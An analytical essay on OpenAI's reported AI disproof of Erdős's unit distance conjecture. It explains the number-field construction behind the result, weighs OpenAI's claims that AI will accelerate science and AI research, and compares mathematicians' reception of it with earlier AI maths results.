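# The unit distance disproof as evidence that AI is speeding up science

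## What did OpenAI's model prove?

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed this geometry problem in 1946 and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Most specialists agreed with him for eighty years. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased AI models had disproved the conjecture.

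Company leaders, mathematicians, AI safety groups and essayists soon cited the disproof in arguments about much more than geometry. These arguments often fail to separate the claims that AI can do original mathematics, that it speeds up science as a whole, and that it can take over AI research itself. The disproof is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others, and its strength depends partly on what kind of theorem it is.

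### The problem and its history

Let u(n) be the largest number of unit-distance pairs that any arrangement of n points can have. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* uses the example of nine dots. With unit spacing, they form 8 pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. As OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement, a line of n points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, because almost every point in the grid has one neighbour to its right and one above it.

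Both counts are proportional to n. The harder question is whether the number of pairs per point can keep rising with n, and how fast. Mathematicians measure this growth with an exponent. If u(n) grew like n, a hundred times as many points would give a hundred times as many pairs, and if it grew like n^1.5, they would give a thousand times as many. Constant factors such as the 2 in 2n don't matter here, because n raised to any fixed power greater than 1 eventually overtakes 2n, and even 1000n.

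In 1946, Erdős proved upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of unit distances among n points in the plane. The upper bound, a constant times n^(3/2), has a short proof. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so no two points of the set can share three unit-distance neighbours, and a standard counting argument then gives the bound. The lower bound came from a carefully rescaled square grid with n^(1+C/log log n) unit distances, where C is a positive constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero extremely slowly as n grows.

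Erdős conjectured that the grid was essentially the best possible. The strong form of this unit distance conjecture is that u(n) < n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. The weaker and more often quoted form is u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. This would mean that once n is large enough, no arrangement of n points has n^1.001 unit distances, and the same would hold for any other fixed exponent above 1.

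In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the upper bound to O(n^(4/3)), meaning at most a constant times n^(4/3). Nobody has improved that exponent since. Some indirect evidence supported Erdős's conjecture. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann showed that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, n points have at most n log₂ n unit distances, well below the conjectured bound. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and had raised this to $500 by 1995, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper nine outside mathematicians wrote to explain OpenAI's result.

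OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that u(n) ≥ n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n. This disproves both forms of the conjecture, because the extra term in Erdős's exponent tends to zero as n grows and so eventually falls below δ.

### How Erdős's grid works

The disproof generalises Erdős's construction, so it is worth seeing why a grid does as well as it does.

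A 100 × 100 grid of integer points has 19,800 pairs of points at distance 1 and 72,144 pairs at distance √65. The second count is higher because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², which gives a point in the middle of the grid 16 neighbours at that distance, counting both orders and all signs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts each of those pairs exactly one unit apart. Replacing 65 with 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32 neighbours and 98,176 pairs, even though more points near the edge are missing some of their neighbours.

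Some numbers are so productive because of how they factor in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by its conjugate a − bi gives a² + b², the squared length of the step (a, b). Every ordinary prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is no longer prime in this larger system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

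To find steps of squared length 65, then, choose one factor from the pair for 5, one from the pair for 13, and multiply:

- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

With k different primes there are 2^k ways to choose, and multiplying by 1, −1, i or −i gives 4 × 2^k steps in total. So each extra prime doubles the number of unit-distance neighbours.

The size of the grid limits how many primes the construction can use. The product m of the primes is the squared length of the steps, so if m gets close to n, the steps run off the edge of the grid. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, a write-up that the computer scientist William Gasarch had ChatGPT produce, keeps m below n/100. Each new prime is larger than the one before, so only about log n / log log n of them fit under that limit. Two raised to that power is n^(C/log log n), which is Erdős's extra factor, and the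 log log n in it comes from the growth of the primes.

### More factors from the same primes

OpenAI's model avoided this problem by keeping a fixed set of primes and changing the number system. A number field is a system of numbers that extends the rationals in the way the Gaussian integers extend the integers. Its degree is the number of rational coordinates needed to specify one element, so the field of numbers a + bi with rational a and b has degree 2. The proof starts from a field L of some large degree f whose numbers are all real, however L is placed inside the complex numbers. It then adds i to get a field K of degree 2f.

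In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 breaks into one conjugate pair of factors, while in K a suitable prime breaks into f conjugate pairs. A fixed set of t such primes gives tf pairs, and so 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. Raising the degree of the field therefore increases the number of choices without requiring larger primes.

The construction improves on Erdős's bound only when the degree of the field goes to infinity, so replacing the Gaussian integers with a single well-chosen field isn't enough. Will Sawin, a Princeton number theorist, explains in a contribution to Alon and colleagues that fixing any field of this type and letting the primes grow, as Erdős did, gives Erdős's bound again. That calculation gives no reason to think the choice of field matters.

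Two points are one unit apart when their difference, as a complex number, has absolute value 1. Dividing a nonzero number by its conjugate always produces such a difference. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which corresponds to the 3-4-5 triangle. The model used the same method in K, but unique factorisation into primes can fail there. The factors are instead "ideals", objects that stand in for missing numbers, and a product of ideals need not correspond to an actual number.

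The class number h(K) measures how badly this fails. Ideals fall into h(K) classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to an actual number. Since there are 2^(tf) products and only h(K) classes, some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of the products. Dividing each of these by one fixed member of the class, and then dividing each resulting number by its conjugate, gives at least 2^(tf)/h(K) different numbers of absolute value 1. The argument works only if h(K) grows more slowly than 2^(tf).

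To get back to the plane, the proof first represents each element of K by f complex coordinates, one for each essentially different way of placing K inside the complex numbers. The elements with a suitable fixed denominator form a lattice, a regular grid in a space of 2f real dimensions. The numbers from the previous step belong to this lattice and have absolute value 1 in all f coordinates.

The next step is to take a shifted copy of the lattice and keep only the points whose coordinates all lie within a distance R of zero. Adding one of the special numbers moves a point by exactly 1 in each coordinate, so if R is large, only a small proportion of points move out of this range in any one coordinate. These losses compound over f coordinates, but R can be large enough that they cancel only part of the gain. The last step is to keep only the first coordinate of each point. No two lattice points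 land on the same spot, and each pair that differed by a special number lands exactly one unit apart.

The resulting set of points is a projection of a high-dimensional grid onto the plane, but it looks nothing like a grid. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Scientific American that it is too difficult to draw, even for a small number of points.

Suppose h(K) is at most H^f for some constant H, and let γ = t log 2 − log H. If γ is positive, the shadow has at most e^(Bf) points for a constant B, while the number of unit-distance pairs per point is at least ½e^(γf/2). Both expressions are exponential in f, so the number of pairs per point is at least half of a fixed positive power of the number of points, n. δ comes from this power. The number of binary choices here is proportional to f, and so at least proportional to log n, compared with about log n / log log n in Erdős's grid.

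### Why the fields exist

This argument assumes that there are infinitely many fields, of growing degree, in which the same t primes split completely and the class number stays under H^f. Class numbers are hard to control directly, but they can be bounded in terms of the discriminant, a number attached to every field that shows, among other things, which primes behave irregularly ("ramify") in it. For that bound to be strong enough, the discriminant must grow no faster than exponentially in the degree, and in many natural families of fields it grows faster.

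Number theorists already had a source of suitable fields in infinite class field towers. To build a tower, one starts with a field, passes to a larger one in which no further primes ramify, and repeats. Each step raises the degree while the discriminant, measured per unit of degree, stays the same. Some towers, however, stop after finitely many steps.

Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a criterion for when a tower goes on forever. The symmetries of the tower form a group, which one can describe by generators (basic symmetries that combine to give all the others) and relations (equations that the generators satisfy). A finite group of the relevant kind with d generators must have more than d²/4 relations. If the group has d²/4 relations or fewer, it is infinite, and so is the tower. Forcing a prime to split completely at every level adds a few relations, so one can force a number of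 primes proportional to d² to split and still guarantee that the tower is infinite.

The model's original answer, which OpenAI reproduced in full, starts from a cubic field (degree 3) in which ℓ primes ramify. The group then has d ≥ ℓ − 1 generators, and the model required about d²/100 primes to split, which is well within the limit. So t grows like ℓ², while log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ. For large enough ℓ the quadratic term is larger, so γ is positive and the conjecture is false.

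The version by Alon and colleagues is simpler and uses explicit numbers. They build a tower in which only 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 ramify and the prime 101 splits completely. The group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations. Because 6 is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, the tower is infinite. Using one prime instead of many would normally leave too few choices, so they take high powers of its factors. The full proof takes a few pages and assumes some algebraic number theory.

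### How big the improvement is

OpenAI's proof shows that δ is positive without computing it. The simplified version gives δ ≈ 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened each step of the argument and raised δ to a little over 0.014.

If δ = 0.014, the factor n^δ is about 1.2 when n is a million and about 25 when n is 10^100, which is far more points than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem covers infinitely many n but not every n, so it doesn't guarantee an arrangement with that many unit distances at either size.

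The new arrangement would have no practical use, because grids produce more unit-distance pairs until n is enormous. At a million points, n^1.014 comes to about 1.2 million pairs, and the plain square grid already has nearly 2 million. At 10^100 points, more than forty suitable primes fit into the product used to rescale Erdős's grid, and each one doubles the number of neighbours at unit distance. A typical point then has trillions of them, against the 25 or so that the formula suggests. But the conjecture was about the growth rate, and Erdős's exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows while 1.014 stays fixed. Comparing only the leading terms, a rough calculation puts the crossover at values of n with something like 10^21 digits.

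OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by construction. The conjecture limits how many unit distances any arrangement of n points can have. Proving it would have required ruling out every arrangement above that limit, including ones nobody had imagined, but disproving it only required exhibiting some. A single arrangement would not have been enough, however many unit distances it had, because the conjecture applies only once n is large enough. An infinite family of arrangements with n growing without bound disproves it, even if the family skips most values of n.

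The true exponent is unknown, but it lies between Sawin's lower bound of 1.014 and the upper bound of 4/3 proved in 1984. By late May, the public table *Erdős unit distance exponent* listed unverified improvements of the lower bound to about 1.036. Sawin also showed that the present method cannot get past about 1.243 unless someone improves its basic counting steps. Even the best choice of fields and primes would therefore leave a gap below 4/3, and closing it will take either a different construction or the first improvement to the upper bound since 1984.

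### The announcement

OpenAI published the result on 20 May 2026. It described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through problems at length in many subjects, and said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The model was internal, so the public could not use it. Gasarch recounts in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) that Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model and that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, also at the company, checked the argument. OpenAI then sent a draft to outside mathematicians, several of them number theorists, who confirmed the proof. One of them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, already knew the theory of infinite class field towers and wrote that it did not take long to be convinced.

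## What did Sam Altman and OpenAI say it meant for science?

OpenAI's leaders had been predicting that AI would make discoveries for almost a year before the disproof. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started" and that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was more modest about existing models. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a first "glimmer of AI doing new science", and that the examples so far were "very tiny things" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

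In October 2025 Altman posted on X that OpenAI was aiming for an automated "research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though he said the company might "totally fail" at this. He also wrote in the post that OpenAI's systems might make small new scientific discoveries in 2026 and big ones in 2028. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, later cited the post in its memo on the disproof, *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026).

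About a week after Altman's post, OpenAI repeated the forecast about discoveries in slightly different words in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in "2028 and beyond", though it said it could be wrong. It also wrote that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher" than 20%, because they could already outperform the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. So OpenAI was inferring research ability from success on hard problems six months before it had the unit distance result.

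The disproof looks early by OpenAI's own forecast. Specialists had worked on the problem for eighty years, so solving it was more than a "very small" discovery, and it happened in the first half of 2026. But the forecast covered discoveries of every kind, and mathematics was already one of the models' strongest subjects, so a single early success there is weak evidence that the rest of the forecast was too slow. The disproof doesn't test OpenAI's goals for an automated intern and an automated researcher, since nobody asked the model to do AI research.

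### The week of the announcement

In short comments on the result, Altman called it "a kinda big milestone" and wrote of "complicated feelings", but neither phrase is a claim about science. The comments were reported in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 21, 2026* (2026), an issue of a daily newsletter about AI.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, emphasized how quickly the models had improved instead. He noted that less than a year earlier, the best models had only been at the level of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. His colleague Alexander Wei, who had worked on the Olympiad result, looked further back in *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, an OpenAI podcast episode recorded about a week after the announcement. He said that reasoning models struggled with grade-school mathematics when he became interested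 in them, around the end of 2023.

That is very fast progress, and I think Brown and Wei are right to stress it, though all three of their data points come from mathematics. It is also consistent with the view in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, which describes the result as impressive but not "a radical break from the previous trajectory". Progress was already fast, so a result can be remarkable and still fit the trend.

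OpenAI made its fullest statement in the "Why this matters" section of its announcement. It said that in mathematics, better reasoning can make AI "a stronger research partner", one that could hold together difficult lines of thought, connect distant areas of knowledge and suggest promising paths that experts had not made a priority. OpenAI wrote that if a model can keep a complicated argument coherent and produce work that survives expert scrutiny, those abilities are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. It called them part of its "longer-term path toward more automated research".

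In its boldest sentence, OpenAI wrote that AI is about to take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research", most importantly in AI research. It said that this made it more urgent to understand the next phase of AI development and the difficulty of aligning very intelligent systems, meaning getting them to act as people intend. OpenAI ended the section by reassuring readers that human expertise becomes "more valuable, not less", because people will still choose the problems, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next.

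OpenAI didn't say how much faster any science would go, or by when. It mostly claimed that models will be useful to researchers, which is much weaker than saying that a whole field will produce knowledge faster. It also gave almost no argument for the sentence about AI research. The preceding lines are about why mathematical ability might matter in physics or medicine, and OpenAI gave no reason there for singling out AI research as the most important case.

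The reassurance also fits poorly with the bold sentence, because choosing a problem is a large part of the creative work in most fields. Here Erdős posed the problem, and OpenAI's staff included it in a test set. The model made a real creative contribution with the idea and the proof, but that doesn't include the part of research that OpenAI said people would keep.

### What the researchers said

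The people who ran the model made more cautious claims than those in the announcement. When the podcast's host asked Wei whether models that get better at mathematics also get better at other general problems, he answered, "That's the hypothesis at least". Asked about discoveries in physics, he said he couldn't speak for that field and talked about his own. He said that coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, now did much of his work, and that he was starting to feel that "you can use AI to build AI faster". The next milestone he had in mind was AI that can do AI research.

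Lijie Chen, who ran the model with his colleague Hongxun Wu, said OpenAI would "accelerate science a lot" if every scientist had access to such a model. He acknowledged that "currently it's only on math", but he expected at least theoretical researchers to benefit, since the model's reasoning isn't limited to mathematics.

Chen describes a speed-up that comes from many scientists putting their own questions to the model, not from a laboratory announcing discoveries. It therefore depends on how many scientists use the model and how well it handles problems that OpenAI did not select.

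Chen also said that AI could not yet build a new mathematical theory, and that nobody had really seen it generate completely new ideas from scratch. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

One of the three podcast guests offered a way to estimate when this might change. The length of task that models can handle alone, measured by how long a person would need, doubles every few months. Solving a hard problem can be fairly quick once someone has the right idea, while developing a new kind of mathematics takes people years or decades. If, purely for illustration, a model can now do a week of a mathematician's work and that doubles every four months, it would take nine doublings, or three years, to reach a ten-year project of about 520 weeks. This estimate depends heavily on the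 doubling time, and it assumes that a decade of theory-building differs from a week of problem-solving only in length. Chen's doubts about new theories are a reason to question that assumption.

### The June plan and after

On 8 June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for the company. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed three goals:

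- build an automated AI researcher
- accelerate the economy, partly by accelerating scientific progress
- give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is the industry's term for AI with broadly human-level abilities

Altman and Pachocki expected AI doing AI research to become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. They also gave the reason that the May announcement left out. They argued that alignment is itself a hard research problem, and that human researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside them to make progress fast enough. They did not mention the unit distance result.

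March 2028 is also in the plan, but with a weaker claim. In October Altman had set the goal of a true automated researcher by that month. In June he and Pachocki wrote that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with its staff. That could be true even if people still chose every experiment and interpreted every result. Depending on how one counts, Wei's account of his own working day in May was already close to fitting that description. The disproof did not visibly lead OpenAI to bring its target forward, and the company's public wording about the date became more cautious within three weeks of the announcement.

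The plan's main historical comparison is with electricity. Altman and Pachocki described how power lines reached rural American towns in the 1920s and changed daily life unevenly. They credited electrification with helping to raise lifespans and incomes by the end of the century. If AI follows that pattern, its effect on science could be very large but take decades to arrive.

By August, OpenAI was linking the disproof to the kind of access Chen had talked about. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recalls the May result, introduces ten more and describes a scheme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. The stated aim was to provide "tools that accelerate discovery".

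Altman discussed OpenAI's priorities in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he said that OpenAI had given up good products, including the video generator Sora and the browser Atlas, to concentrate its scarce computing power and staff on general knowledge work, scientific discovery and computing infrastructure. Giving up products is a bigger commitment than publishing a blog post, which suggests that the company means what it says about science.

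In the same interview he admitted to a mistake that bears directly on the argument about science: he had seen a real jump in AI's ability and inferred that an industry would change rapidly. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly. Three years later he said that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. Companies had not changed their purchasing and procedures as fast as the technology changed, and Altman himself still clicked through email and kept to-do lists by hand, although he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

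Altman's forecasts for science nevertheless grew. In October, TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* reported that he would not slow the company's stream of research papers, which academics were calling a "giant bomb". In early December he said AI might help scientists make 100 to 1,000 years of progress in a single year, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. He named computing power and institutions as limits. A drug candidate that AI agents found within weeks would still need trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

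Those limits greatly affect the headline number. If finding a drug candidate takes four years, and testing and approving it takes eight, then cutting the four years to four weeks makes discovery about fifty times faster. The whole process still takes a little over eight years instead of twelve, which is only about one and a half times as fast. Running many searches at once could produce more candidates, but each would need its own trials. A factor of 100 or more is conceivable only in fields where thinking takes up almost all of the time, or where the other steps speed up as well.

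### The argument in steps

OpenAI never laid out its reasoning formally. Put together from the announcement and the podcast, the argument from the disproof to faster science goes roughly like this:

1. The model can reason at length, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that experts accept. *The proof supports this directly.*
2. The model is general-purpose. *The proof is compatible with this, but the evidence is OpenAI's account of how it built and ran the model.*
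3. The same abilities are useful in other sciences, and the model has them there too. *The proof does not test this.*
4. A shortage of these abilities is a large part of what holds those sciences back. *OpenAI did not state this, and the proof has no bearing on it.*
5. Therefore research in those sciences will speed up.

The evidence for the model's reasoning is about as strong as such evidence gets, because anyone with the right training can read the proof and confirm that it is valid and that it applies algebraic number theory to plane geometry. The model's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working, ran to about 125 pages, according to the podcast. A single proof shows that a model can produce work like this, but not how often it does.

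Outsiders have much less evidence about the model's generality, because a proof looks the same whether it comes from a specialised system or a general one. Wei said on the podcast that he and his colleagues had also used the model for coding, in place of the one then in Codex, and that it worked well. This is useful evidence, though it comes from inside the company and concerns another subject where a computer can check much of the work. It is also unclear from the phrase "not trained specifically for mathematics" how much mathematics the training contained. A general-purpose model could have had a lot of practice at proofs and very little at, say, planning experiments in cell biology.

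The argument is weakest when it extends to other sciences, because the claim is ambiguous. It could mean only that coherent reasoning is useful in biology, which few people would deny. But the conclusion follows only if the model also reasons about biology as well as it does about number theory, and Wei called something close to this a hypothesis. OpenAI said mathematics is such a clear test because its problems are precise and people can check potential proofs. That is a reason for doubt, because a biologist usually can't tell whether a coherent hypothesis is true by checking the reasoning alone. Showing that the ability carries over would take evidence from those fields.

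Altman's own remarks are some of the best evidence that science has no single bottleneck. In later interviews, he named trials, regulation, computing power and habit as obstacles that a more intelligent model would not remove by itself. The argument could still hold with the weaker premise that reasoning is one bottleneck among several. It would then support a modest speed-up in many fields and a large one in a few, especially theoretical subjects, which is close to what Chen said.

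The claim about AI research needs a separate argument. AI research is partly mathematical and largely done in code, so the disproof may be stronger evidence about AI research than about medicine. But researchers also have to decide which expensive experiments to run and work out what the results mean, and a proof in geometry doesn't test either skill.

### Commercial interest

OpenAI had a large financial interest in how people interpreted the result. The Innermost Loop reported the day after the announcement that the company was preparing to file for a share listing, possibly within days. Song (2026), in *Altman Insight Feed · 2026-05-28 Daily Digest*, reported that OpenAI planned to file within days or weeks and list in the fall, after a judge had dismissed a lawsuit by Elon Musk that threatened the plan. A 22 May headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page referred to a "trillion-dollar IPO".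 A company worth that much has to persuade investors that its products will do far more than answer questions and write code, and speeding up all of science is an attractive example.

The sales interest also showed in a smaller way when the podcast's host asked how a researcher should get started, and Wu first advised buying a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Four days after the "trillion-dollar" headline, Fortune ran another saying that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of rival Anthropic, were "walking back" their predictions of mass job losses as they prepared to list their companies. It is hard to know how much the planned listings influenced either man, but the timing is a reason to consider the intended audience of any forecast from that period.

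Outside experts confirmed the proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept the theorem itself. They can work through the version by Alon and colleagues. OpenAI asked for the companion paper, but a commercial motive doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

But the mathematicians checked the proof, not the model's training, and their verification does not support forecasts about medicine or AI research. OpenAI also quoted a strong endorsement from the number theorist Arul Shankar, who said that current models "go beyond just helpers to human mathematicians", but that too is about mathematics. Because OpenAI put the experts' praise and its own predictions on the same page, a reader could easily take the experts' authority on the proof as support for the predictions.

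Some of the company's statements are also more credible because they go against its commercial interest. Wei declined to say that the model's ability would carry over to physics, and Bubeck declined to say that the model had invented something fundamentally new, though both had a strong incentive to. I would put more weight on those two remarks than on anything in "Why this matters".

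## Why did mathematicians treat this result differently from earlier AI results?

Many mathematicians withheld praise from the several AI results that appeared in the ten months before the disproof. Mathematicians praised the unit distance result in May 2026 largely because it avoided most of the faults they had found in the earlier ones.

### Medals, old papers and lemmas

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points out of 42, and OpenAI's model got the same total. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, so the contest certified its score and not OpenAI's. The contest is a limited guide to research, though, because the setters of an olympiad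 problem already know a solution and expect a gifted teenager to find one within hours.

OpenAI's next big claim was false. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, who would later help check the disproof, wrote that GPT-5 had found answers to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them, and "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil's post soon disappeared. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) also quotes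 Bloom's view that the model's literature search was impressive enough without the exaggeration.

Genuine solutions followed within months, mostly to minor problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced one on Christmas morning, but another user found that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Several early 2026 solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Bloom noticed that some mathematicians had started to dismiss all of Erdős's problems as easy, and on 16 April he published a "Top 10" list to correct them. The unit distance problem was the only discrete geometry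 problem on the list.

At least one of these earlier solutions was original. Physics World reported that an AI model had solved a problem, chosen by Price, that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. The model abandoned the probabilistic approach that people had always used and produced a proof of less than a page. A model had therefore already surprised experts with its method before the disproof in May, but the disproof answered a much better-known question.

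The most careful attempt to measure AI's research ability was First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes it as a response to years of publicity for olympiad scores and the exaggerated predictions that came with them. The organisers took ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones, from their own unpublished work and gave anyone interested a week to prove them.

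According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, public models proved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests, and a nearly identical proof of one was already in the literature. Outsiders who built scaffolds, software that makes several models check each other's work, solved only one more. The companies' unreleased systems did better. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that OpenAI solved five and Google six, with one of Google's proofs in dispute. Together, the two companies may have solved eight.

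Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared this to finishing graduate school. But it was hard to know how much credit the models deserved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that staff had sometimes suggested strategies worth retrying, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts. The company also withdrew a sixth proof it had first thought correct. Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

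A stricter second round began eight days after the unit distance announcement. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, all built on public models. About 30 experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, and the winning approach to one problem was new and impressed the referees. The systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature.

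Seven out of ten is a high score, but a mathematician had already solved each problem with a proof of at most eight pages. By contrast, nobody knew whether the unit distance conjecture was true, or whether existing methods could settle it.

### Five grounds for praise

The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper agreed that the disproof was impressive but judged it by different standards. The result does much better on some of these standards than on others, so it helps to consider them separately.

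The simplest reason is that the problem was famous. Bloom counted at least 14 publications in which Erdős discussed it, and Noga Alon, a Princeton combinatorialist, had often heard Erdős mention it in lectures. Alon wrote in the companion paper that "every mathematician working in Combinatorial Geometry thought about this problem", and called the solution an outstanding achievement because many excellent researchers had tried and failed to find one.

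Eighty years of failure is weaker evidence of difficulty here than it usually is. Bloom thinks people spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture. Those attempts were bound to fail because the conjecture is false, so they are little evidence of how hard it was to find a counterexample. Many people with the right tools had never looked for one. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, hadn't heard of the problem until they saw OpenAI's solution, and Litt knew little more than the statement.

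Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion. He added that no earlier AI proof had come close. Newspapers and essayists repeated his verdict more than any other, but Gowers also wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. His verdict therefore depends heavily on the importance of the question and on what his colleagues told him. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto, who had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, said he would accept the paper for any journal.

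Shankar made the strongest claim for originality. He wrote that specialists in his area often fix the primes and vary the field, but much less often let the degree of the fields grow as well. He called the result "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one, and concluded that current models can have original ideas and carry them out.

The introduction to the companion paper lists many precedents. Hendrik Lenstra used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used them to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used a similar counting argument to find special elements of number fields. But codes and sphere packings are high-dimensional problems, so a high-dimensional lattice is a natural tool for them. Most of the model's originality lies in using one for a question about points in the plane, where it is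 a much less natural choice. William Gasarch, who was not among the invited commentators, wrote in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* that the line between combining known ideas and inventing new ones is very thin.

The depth of the tools is a weaker reason for praise than it first appears. Alon called them fairly sophisticated, and Bloom said the number theory needed for such questions can be very deep. However, the deepest step in the proof is the theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, which the model could cite without proving. Each new lemma takes less than a page to prove in the human version. Victor Wang, another co-author, estimated that a reader needs only one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory.

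Litt judged the result by whether he would care about it if it implied nothing about future AI. An olympiad medal fails this test, since nobody needed another solution to those problems. Litt wrote that the disproof was the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". His judgement depends partly on the result being autonomous. Gowers also stressed that nobody had intervened after giving the model the problem, though some critics dispute this.

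Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. The proof shows that number theory has far more to contribute to such questions than people suspected. But it contains no powerful new geometric tools or unexpected structural results, and he thought some specialists would be disappointed by how little they would learn from it. He has since helped to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture with related techniques, which supports his "yes".

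Will Sawin, who sharpened the model's bound, examined whether the method might extend to other problems. One natural target is the distinct distances problem, which is to find the smallest number of different distances that n points can have between them. Here a prime of size q improves the count only by a factor of about 1 + 1/q, rather than doubling it as before, so a prime of size 101 adds about 1%. Making enough primes meet the required conditions loses far more than these small gains add. Sawin also found serious obstacles for unit distances in three dimensions.

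### Why a proof would have impressed them more

Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening considering whether it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, which he described as a big relief.

Gowers reasoned that a model might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof would probably have required a major new idea. He drew a comparison with Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who almost completely solved the distinct distances problem in 2011 with tools that nobody had expected to see in that area and that were later used to solve many other problems. He said he was describing what he could imagine before he saw the solution, not how the model had found it.

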